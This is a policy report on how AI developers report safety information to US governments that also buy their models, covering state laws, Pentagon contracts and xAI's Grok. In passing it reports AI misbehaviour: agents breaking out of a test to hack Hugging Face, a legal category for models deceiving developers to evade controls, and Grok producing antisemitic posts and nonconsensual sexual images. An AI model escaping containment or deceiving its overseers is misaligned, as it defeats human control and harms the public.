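# When the Government That Receives AI Safety Reports Is Also the Developer's Customer and Partner

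## How reports to government are meant to restrain developers, and how a conflict of interest could interfere

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, report to governments on what their models can do and on serious failures. Some of these reports are required by law, and others are made by agreement. They are supposed to restrain the companies, because a public office that learns of a dangerous model early enough can warn others, press for a fix or try to keep the model from spreading. The governments that receive the reports also buy the models, build programmes on them, promote the industry and exchange staff with it. Most evidence on whether those ties weaken the reports comes from the United States and dates from 2025 and 2026.

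In this report, "developer" means such a company, and "notification" means any report it makes to a government about a model, whether or not a law requires it. A capability report is a notification about what a model can do, including test results and any access the developer grants before release. An incident report is a notification that a model or its safeguards caused serious harm, or nearly did. The recipient is the government office that receives a notification.

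### What developers report, and to whom

The earliest American reporting duty came from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to share any results they already had on whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events, or replicate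 itself. The duty applied provisionally to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The reports went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is better known for export controls. The bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September, it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to replace the survey with confidential quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that he called the duty to submit safety tests too burdensome and bad for innovation.

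No federal statute took its place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, has voluntary agreements with the leading developers, as Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes, and an executive order of June 2, 2026 added a voluntary federal review before release. The White House has kept the framework for that review unpublished. In September 2026 Axios' *Scoop* reported, from people who had seen the final copy, that it contained no process for public incident reporting. (The European Union does oblige providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* attributes some missing reports partly to doubt about the duty's scope.)

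The binding American duties therefore come from state law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank survey, lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states that have enacted them. California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The deadlines and penalties in the table come from SB 53 and two sections of the current New York code, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

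| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
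| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from the developer's internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Civil penalty for a large developer | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Anonymised report to governor and lawmakers | Yearly from January 1, 2027 | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
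| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency administers the law in consultation with the Attorney General, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

State law requires developers to report much less about capabilities than the 2023 order did. A large developer in California (one with revenue above $500 million) must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model, so the state sees them when the public does. The only capability information the developer gives the state privately is a quarterly summary about its internal use of models, which may not yet be on sale.

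California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from what counts as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer. A federal purchase can therefore, in principle, reduce a developer's obligations to California. The state may also accept a sufficiently strict federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, and developers that chose the substitute would not need to report incidents to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires a copy of every report. If the federal government writes such a rule, developers could send their incident reports to their largest government customer instead of California's emergency office.

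### Five steps between a report and a restraint

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the reasoning behind the law. Because developers hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the means to check. The evidence is meant mainly to inform later policy, so it restrains developers slowly. This matters when judging a recipient, because an office that files a report without stopping anything may be doing what its legislature intended.

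A notification can restrain a developer, whether slowly or at once, only if five conditions are met: the developer makes the report, the recipient can judge it, the recipient has the power to act on it, the recipient is willing to act, and outsiders can see whether the recipient acted.

Whether a developer must report an incident depends first on how the law defines one. Under California's SB 53, a "critical safety incident" means one of four things: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident; or a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Much alarming behaviour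 fits none of the four. In July 2026 agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Officials' loyalties need not explain that result, since the legislature had set the threshold the year before. But a government's support for an industry can also influence the law itself, and one could still ask why the threshold was so high. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, and its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that this was a mistake.

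An office needs information and staff to judge a report. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. An office could learn from this that something went wrong without learning why. Ziosi and colleagues say the state still needs, among other things, fuller incident information and a stronger evaluation system. Federal capacity is also uneven. Horizon notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has a central role in the June 2026 order, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

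The state laws are weakest in the powers they give government to act on reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no authority to order a fix, delay a release or recall a model. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only if a large developer failed to publish or report as required, made a false or misleading statement, or broke its own published safety framework. A developer that followed its framework and reports a frightening incident honestly and on time has not violated the act. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face it.

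The federal government's power over developers is less clear-cut, because it can use powers written for other purposes. The June order stops short of licensing, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one model. As a large buyer, the government also has commercial leverage that no safety statute gives it. An office with weak formal powers may therefore be part of a government that could do a great deal to restrain developers.

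A conflict of interest most obviously affects whether an office is willing to respond to a report. The office may understand the report and have the means to respond, but hold back because the response would hurt its own government or the official in charge.

An office that fails to act on a report because of a conflict of interest would also prefer that nobody knew. The reporting laws make such a failure easy to conceal, although there are legitimate reasons for their confidentiality rules. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests; the California Legislature's stated reason is that the contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The yearly summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and neither law requires the office to say what it did about any incident. The Commerce Department would have treated the quarterly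 reports under the 2023 order as entirely confidential. Axios reports that the White House presented the 2026 framework to selected companies at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it. Employees can partly get around this secrecy, since SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical-safety risks if they take evidence of a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but those reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

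Inaction alone is weak evidence of a conflict of interest because it has many other possible causes. An office may lack the power to act or the staff to understand a report, or it may have examined the incident and honestly judged it minor. From outside, all of these look the same as unwillingness to act. Political conviction is another possible cause. Trump's stated reason for revoking the 2023 reporting duty was that it burdened innovation, and a president could believe that even if his government bought no AI services. Evidence of a conflict has to be more specific, such as an office's failure to use a power it could have used, gentler treatment of a developer the government relies on than of one it does not, or a record of officials weighing the government's dependence on the developer.

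### Conflicts of interest, capture and the ties in question

A recipient of reports has an institutional conflict of interest when its duty to restrain a developer clashes with its own government's need for that developer or stake in it. An official has a personal conflict of interest when that duty clashes with the official's own money, past employer or job prospects. Neither term implies that anyone has behaved badly. Regulatory capture is the result when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. An office can have an obvious conflict without being captured, and it can be captured without owning a share or signing a contract, for instance because everything it knows about the technology comes from the companies. The companies' wishes are also an unreliable guide to whether capture has occurred. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen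 the law after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The most obvious tie is purchasing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, signed agreements covering ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. Joint programmes create a closer tie, because officials and company engineers work on the same project and share responsibility if it fails. For example, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to run security partnerships with willing AI companies, including joint red-team exercises and help with vetting their staff. The accompanying order also makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models qualify for federal review.

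A government's interest in promoting its AI industry is a less direct conflict and harder to identify. SB 53 opens with a finding that California leads the world in AI, and the same passage appears at the top of the page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* where developers file incident reports. The passage is statutory boilerplate and doesn't prove bias, but it shows that the same government wants both to promote the AI industry and to restrain developers.

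Officials' shares in AI developers and staff moves between government and industry create personal conflicts of interest. The field is so small that these moves are hard to avoid. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves can bring an office expertise it lacks, but they can also mean that officials review reports from companies they may later work for.

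Developers also depend on the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, points out that they need the executive branch for chip export licences, antitrust decisions and the security approvals that decide which products agencies may buy. A company in that position learns to anticipate what its evaluator would like, without being asked. The commentary warns in particular that an administration could use its testing role to obtain models that favour the administration. On this view, a conflict of interest could make the government overbearing towards developers.

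### Two kinds of customer, and a worked example

Suppose an office acts on a notification when the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm it counts, exceeds what it would lose by acting. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose an office estimates a 2% chance of serious harm that would cost $10 billion, so the expected harm is $200 million. Because acting would cost only $50 million in staff time, legal fights and delay, the office acts.

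If the same office depends on the model for its daily work, acting also means switching the model off and losing $300 million of operations, which raises the cost from $50 million to $350 million. The expected harm to the public is still $200 million, but acting now costs more than that, so the office does nothing.

However, a government that uses a model is also at risk from its failures. If the office's own use exposes it to another $10 billion of harm, the total expected harm is 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million. That is more than $350 million, so the office acts again.

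In symbols, write *p* for the probability, *H* for the public harm, *E* for the extra harm to which the office's own use exposes it, *C* for the ordinary cost of acting and *L* for the operations lost. The office acts if

*p* (*H* + *E*) > *C* + *L*.

For an office with no stake in the model, *E* and *L* are zero, so it acts whenever *p* is above *C*/*H*, which is 0.5% with these figures. The customer acts only when *p* is above 350/20,000, or 1.75%. Both act at 2%, but between 0.5% and 1.75% only the disinterested office does. The customer is the stricter of the two only when *L*/*E* is smaller than *C*/*H*, which here means that switching the model off must cost less than $50 million in lost operations. An agency that can move to a rival's model within days might meet that condition, but one that has built its systems around a single supplier probably would not.

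This leaves two reasonable hypotheses. The first is that the recipient ignores the reports because its government has come to depend on the model. Any serious response would interrupt the service or embarrass the people who bought it, and the interruption is certain while the harm is not. An official may also have a personal reason not to act, such as owning shares in the developer. The value of those shares is trivial compared with $10 billion of public harm, but the official making the decision would bear the entire loss on them.

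On the second hypothesis, the recipient is a customer exposed to the product's risks, who wants a safe product and has the leverage to get it. It can demand test results before it signs a contract, make repairs a condition of renewal, and learn things from daily use that would not appear on an incident form. It can often avoid the all-or-nothing choice in the example, because if it demands a fix, the model may keep running and *L* may stay close to zero. Where the law gives the recipient no power, as in most of the American arrangements, a contract may be its only means of influence.

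In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department, which was the recipient of the first federal safety reports, gave a buyer's reasons for wanting both more AI models and safer ones. One reason it gave for collecting reports was that the government must be ready to ensure that American models "are available to the defense industrial base", and needed to know whether to stimulate their development. The department also argued that the government needed to know how companies had tested their models, because unreliable ones could cause accidents in defence work, where the margin for error is small.

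The argument that an exposed customer will be vigilant applies only to the customer's own risks, a limit that the formula partly hides. *E* covers only harm that reaches the government through its own use, such as leaked secrets, faulty analysis or sabotage by a tampered model. If a member of the public uses the commercial version to attack a hospital, the harm belongs in *H*, which an agency may give less weight or regard as another agency's responsibility. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that the executive branch has every reason to catch a model that secretly favours its developer, but no such reason to look for one that favours the executive. The customer's leverage also depends on its ability to stop using the developer's products, so a rise in *L* weakens the second hypothesis while strengthening the first.

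If dependence makes recipients overlook problems, their responses should become slower and milder as their government relies more on a developer, and they should treat a developer it hardly uses more harshly for a similar incident. If exposure to a model's risks makes recipients careful, their demands should be toughest for the models their government runs itself, and should concern security and reliability more than dangers to outsiders. The best evidence for deciding between these hypotheses would come from comparing how recipients with different ties to a developer respond to the same incident, or how one recipient responds to similar incidents before and after its government becomes a customer.

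## The 2025 defence contracts and the models made for government

On July 14, 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, announced contract awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The money was minor for the department and soon became minor for the companies too. For safety reports, the money matters less than how much the military had come to rely on the models by the time it had a reason to drop one.

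### Four awards of up to $200 million

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. CDAO (2025) said the four companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for uses including combat, intelligence and ordinary business systems. The department had been more hesitant before. It studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing it as an area for continued investment, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

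The Pentagon had already announced OpenAI's award on June 16, in its daily list of contracts. A ceiling is only the most the government can pay under an agreement, so it is a poor guide to what a developer earns. The government owes money only as it commits funds to particular work, and at signing it committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes an older example. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but the work produced no effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned the contract to another company.

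Even if the department paid all four contracts up to their ceilings, the total of $800 million would be less than 0.1% of its $1 trillion budget for 2026. According to Toh and Ayoub, it plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System alone, a platform that gathers military data and offers AI tools for tasks such as choosing targets. Google also shares a 2022 defence cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

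CDAO describes its mission as accelerating the adoption of AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) notes that it also sets AI standards for the department. An official there who finds a model unfit for use slows the adoption that the office exists to speed up. However, developers do not send their legally required notifications to CDAO. The overlap between overseeing and buying models is closer at the NSA, which decides which models qualify for federal review and is part of the department that buys them.

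### What the contract form leaves to negotiation

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis by a scholar of procurement law, describes Anthropic's award as a two-year "other transaction agreement" for a prototype. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes all four awards as two-year contracts, although the Pentagon's June notice gave July 2026 as the expected completion date for OpenAI's. An other transaction agreement is a US contract that is not governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying things. The regulation supplies default clauses that apply even if nobody asks for them. The parties to an other transaction agreement start with far fewer defaults and negotiate most of the terms themselves, within the limits of federal law.

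Under an ordinary contract, for example, the government can end the deal at its convenience, and a company that disagrees must usually keep working and seek compensation later under the Contract Disputes Act. That act does not cover other transaction agreements. Tillipman explains that these agreements include termination rights, remedies and dispute procedures only if the parties wrote them in.

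The same reasoning applies to safety incidents. A contract would include a duty to tell the Pentagon about a serious failure, or a right to suspend the agreement after one, only if the negotiators had written it in. CDAO's announcement gives the ceiling and purpose of the awards but no terms. OpenAI has disclosed some language from a later agreement on classified use, but the clauses that Tillipman analyses concern how the government may use the model, such as for domestic surveillance, and do not settle what OpenAI must report about it. She argues that the public cannot assess how such terms work without the full text.

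The lack of a right to suspend may matter less than it seems, because a military that distrusts a model can tell its staff to stop using it. A suspension clause would mainly help the military get money back or force a repair. A duty to report is harder to replace, since the buyer cannot respond to a failure it never hears about.

In some deployments, though, the developer may be the last to learn of a failure. Claude, Anthropic's model, runs on classified networks through the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman points out that the rights and restrictions in such an arrangement may be spread over several contracts, including a private one between Palantir and the developer. If Claude produced a dangerous error inside Maven, military operators or Palantir's engineers might see it well before Anthropic did, and a law requiring developers to report incidents would not help much.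 OpenAI says that its agreement on classified use leaves it in control of access and monitoring, with cleared staff involved, so it would probably learn of a failure sooner.

Tillipman's larger objection is that the United States has started to govern military AI through private bargains, which bind only the companies that sign them and can be rewritten in days. The criticism is fair, but the same flexibility would let a buyer secure prompt incident reports, access to test results and a right to demand repairs through an other transaction agreement, without waiting for Congress. The outcome therefore depends more on what the buyer asks for than on the form of the contract.

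In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days, which in practice meant removing any vendor restriction that went beyond the law. He also told it to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. His memo, which Tillipman quotes, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

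That sentence is more specific evidence of an institutional conflict of interest than anything in the awards themselves, because it shows a senior official weighing the government's need for the models against a known safety problem and putting the need first. The evidence is limited because Hegseth was setting purchasing policy, not responding to an incident report, and someone with no stake in any developer could sincerely believe that a slower military would be in more danger. But an official who received a report of misaligned behaviour after January 2026 would have known that the Secretary had already judged moving slowly to be the greater risk.

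### Models adapted for government, for a dollar or less

Each of the four developers also offers a product for government use. A government-tailored model is a commercial model adapted for this purpose, but the companies' announcements describe quite different kinds of adaptation. Some of the products differ from the commercial versions mainly in how they are packaged.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. Its features largely match those of the business version, but an agency can host it in its own Microsoft cloud and manage security and privacy itself. Google announced Gemini for Government in August 2025. It combines Google's existing models with search across an agency's documents, a research tool and ready-made agents, and it runs on cloud services that already have federal security approval. xAI launched Grok for Government in July 2025 as a set of its existing products, including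 Grok 4, and offered to build custom models for national security customers with help from engineers who hold security clearances.

Anthropic was the most explicit about changing how the model behaves. When it announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refuse less often when handling classified information. It also claimed that they better understand intelligence and defence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. Anthropic said it had put the models through the same safety testing as its other Claude models.

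It can be sensible for a government model to refuse fewer requests than a commercial one. A commercial model may decline to summarise a document marked secret because the user appears to be handling a leak, but when the user is an analyst with a clearance, that refusal is a fault. The change complicates reporting, however. Test results for the public version of a model do not necessarily describe the version an agency uses, so a capability report could be accurate and still leave out risks the government itself faces. A government that requested fewer refusals is also badly placed to complain if the model later helps with something it should have declined. An investigation would have to consider whether the developer's work or the government's specification was at fault.

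Civilian agencies may soon ask for similar changes. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration has proposed a contract clause that would bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Some of these refusals reflect commercial caution or taste, but others are safeguards whose failure a developer might have to report.

Developers charged almost nothing for access under the agency's 2025 agreements. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per federal agency for a year, and Anthropic also asked for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini for Government, and xAI charged 42 cents for Grok under an 18-month deal signed in September. The developers earned no meaningful income from these deals and presumably hoped that civil servants would come to rely on the products and agencies would pay more later.

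These deals make conflicts of interest harder to measure because the size of a contract no longer indicates how closely an agency is tied to a developer. An agency might run much of its paperwork through a model while paying only a nominal price. But nominal prices also let an agency run two or three competing models cheaply, which makes it easier to drop one of them. Whether an agency ends up closely tied to one developer depends on how deeply it builds the product into its systems, which can't be inferred from the price.

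### From one classified supplier to several

The military's dependence began with Anthropic, which says in a statement that it was the first developer of leading models to work on the government's classified networks and that it has supported the military since June 2024. Tillipman, citing the Washington Post, writes that by early 2026 Claude was generating proposed targets for the campaign in Iran through Maven. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has also certified xAI's Grok for classified systems.

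Unclassified use spread faster. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million military, civilian and contractor personnel. It started with Gemini for Government, and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join it. A chatbot on a website is fairly easy to replace, because staff can put the same question to another one. The model in Maven is harder to replace, because it is connected to military data, permissions and procedures that people have tested together, and switching models means repeating some of that work.

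These switching costs were tested in late February 2026, when a dispute over usage limits led the government to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The military reportedly kept using Claude in Iran. The Washington Post, as cited by Tillipman, reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that if Anthropic had ordered them to stop, the administration would have used government powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

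Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June, about three and a half months after the break, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The department also said it would no longer rely on a single AI provider and would give its forces a range of systems. It had reached agreements with eight technology companies in May.

So the Pentagon in 2026 could move to a rival supplier, but not within days. The two-thirds figure calls for some caution because the department published it on social media during a dispute with the supplier, when it had strong reason to look independent. The figure also counts workflows without weighting them by importance, and the remaining third may well have included the hardest to replace.

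This episode also differs from a safety incident. The government wanted to leave Anthropic, and was willing to accept the disruption because of a political and legal quarrel. To act on an incident report, officials would have to accept similar disruption over a risk that might never materialise, and drop a supplier they were otherwise happy with. The episode shows that the government can give up a model it depends on, but it is weaker evidence that officials would do so because of a report.

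If the Pentagon can send work to Google or OpenAI when xAI's model misbehaves, it loses less by suspending the model and should have less reason to ignore the problem. But having several suppliers only makes the government less dependent on each company, not on the industry as a whole. If an incident report concerned a weakness that all the leading models share, such as vulnerability to a technique for getting round their safeguards, the Pentagon would have no safe model to switch to.

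### What the contracts are worth to the developers

The table below compares each company's annualized revenue with $100 million a year from its award. That figure assumes the Pentagon pays the full $200 million ceiling in equal parts over two years, which is probably generous. The Anthropic figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 come from its stock-market filing, as reported by Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, and the third-quarter figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, the only comparable figure is SpaceX's total revenue, taken from Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The OpenAI and Alphabet figures are the companies' own.

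| Company and period | Revenue at a yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | 4.3% |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | About $10 billion | 1% |
| SpaceX including xAI, 2025 | $18.7 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67.2 billion | 0.15% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2024 | $350 billion | 0.03% |

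The maximum value of Anthropic's award equalled about a month of the company's revenue when the company won it, but little more than a day's revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026), which relied on an Anthropic prospectus that Reuters had seen before the public filing. This figure could understate the relationship. Part of the military uses Claude through Palantir, and Anthropic may count that income as a sale to a company. The figure may also reflect the loss of federal business after February, depending on the period it covers. Even so, it would have to be very wrong for the government to be an important customer.

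This weakens the argument that a government can use its purchases to make developers safer. A customer has leverage when losing its business would hurt the supplier, and Anthropic could lose all its government contracts with little effect on its revenue. It accepted the loss of federal business when it refused to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. A developer might be less resistant to a demand for a safety repair, since it has its own reasons to fix a dangerous fault, but then the contract would not be the reason it agreed.

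In remarks to staff that Tillipman quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI even if its safety systems annoyed officials. He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. If he is right, a buyer with several suppliers has considerable leverage after all, because each supplier knows another is ready to replace it. But competition gives the buyer more of whatever it asks for, and the Pentagon's documented request in 2026 was for fewer restrictions.

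The developers depend on the government much more as a regulator than as a customer. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the February measures could cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also recalled that export restrictions in June had led it to switch off two models for all its customers. The government provides less than 1% of the company's sales, but its restrictions temporarily stopped all sales of those models. Anthropic also warned in the filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

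So the government and the developers have power over each other, which weakens notifications in two ways. In daily operations the government needs the developers more than they need its money, which discourages it from acting on what they report. The government can also do a developer enormous legal and political harm, which may lead the developer to say less in a report than it otherwise would.

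xAI's position is different. Work for US agencies made up a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or about $3.7 billion, Washington Technology reports. That figure covers the entire company, which began as a rocket business, so it says little about sales of Grok. But SpaceX has told investors that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The government in turn relies on SpaceX to launch its satellites and astronauts. An official who considered suspending Grok after an incident would be dealing with a supplier that the government needs for reasons unrelated to AI, and the $200 million ceiling on the Grok award captures almost none of that dependence.

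## xAI: purchases that continued through public incidents, and an official's shares

Grok, xAI's chatbot, runs on the social network X, which Elon Musk also controls, so its worst failures have happened in public. Nobody needed to report them to the federal government, and no official could have kept them quiet. The case can therefore show whether a government that knew about a supplier's failures changed its purchasing, but not whether it would suppress a safety report.

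### Two scandals and three agreements

On July 8, 2025, after an update by xAI, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". A Turkish court blocked some of its posts that week over insults to President Erdoğan, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. Six days after the antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced that xAI was one of the four winners of its $200 million awards. A spokesperson told Mathews (2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*) that the department was "excited to work" with the companies.

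The six days between the posts and the award prove little by themselves, because the department had probably settled the award before the posts appeared. But it had months afterwards to question xAI, and members of Congress raised issues it could have pursued. *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (Jewish Insider, 2025) reports that ten Jewish House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Musk could alter the answers given by Grok's government version on his own, and whether the department had audited Grok. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked who would be accountable if Grok failed in military use and requested an answer by September 24, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). No reply to either letter appears to have become public.

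On December 22, 2025, the War Department announced a second agreement, which would put Grok on GenAI.mil, the department's AI website for staff, from early 2026. Staff could use Grok with sensitive but unclassified information and would get "real‑time global insights" from X, the network where Grok had posted its messages in July.

The second scandal broke within weeks. X users were using Grok to make sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. Warren (2026), in a further letter to Hegseth, cites researchers' estimate that Grok produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation of X, and several American state attorneys general began their own investigations. Musk said xAI would limit the image tools to paying customers.

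The Pentagon continued to adopt Grok. In January Hegseth publicly welcomed it to the department's list of AI suppliers and criticised models that "won't allow you to fight wars", according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In February the department signed a third agreement, which allowed Grok on classified systems. Grok was already available on some unclassified military systems. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), xAI had lifted its ordinary safeguards there, as OpenAI and Google had for their models.

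Grok's launch on GenAI.mil slipped to August 31, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The delay probably had little to do with Grok's behaviour, since ChatGPT went live on the site the same day after a similar wait.

The department's purchases can reasonably be defended, because both scandals harmed members of the public and a logistics officer summarising contracts is not going to ask for either kind of output. In the earlier formula, the public harm *H* was large while the extra harm *E* to the government itself was small. This defence is weaker for the July incident, which showed that one update could change Grok's behaviour sharply. A military user would want to know that the government version was separate and that somebody tested each change to it. The House Democrats were in effect asking about this when they asked about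 an audit.

### Warnings from inside the government

Officials had also warned privately about Grok, and many of their concerns were about the government's own security. The main account, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the reviews. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok. Its staff found the training data hard to trace and the safeguards weak, and thought xAI had done too little adversarial testing of its model. In November 2024, a classified NSA review found security problems in Grok that it did not find in other models, including Claude.

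More recent tests suggested that Grok was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or biased material in the data a model learns from. A General Services Administration (GSA) team told the agency's leaders that Grok tended to comply with unsafe requests when it ran without extra protections. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, raised similar concerns with his superiors. He left in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the Journal.

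The warnings had some effect. The NSA's findings discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The GSA kept Grok out of USAi, a site where federal employees try out different models, largely because of safety concerns. Officials there were still told to add xAI's logo, so the site displayed it without offering the model. But the GSA kept Grok on the list of products that agencies may buy. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, told the Journal that the agency had followed its established procedures. Asked about the department's plans, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok.

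These warnings are better evidence than the public scandals. A customer that is careful because a model's faults could hurt it should care a great deal about poisoned data and weak security, but the Pentagon went on to give this model access to its most sensitive networks. It may have dealt with the problems first, for example by isolating the model or testing a hardened version. In a March 2026 letter, Warren asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems the NSA and GSA had found, and what tests it had run. She requested answers by March 30, but none appears to be public.

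Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI's amended agreement has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released papers on xAI and Google have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements on classified use, where one would expect to find it.

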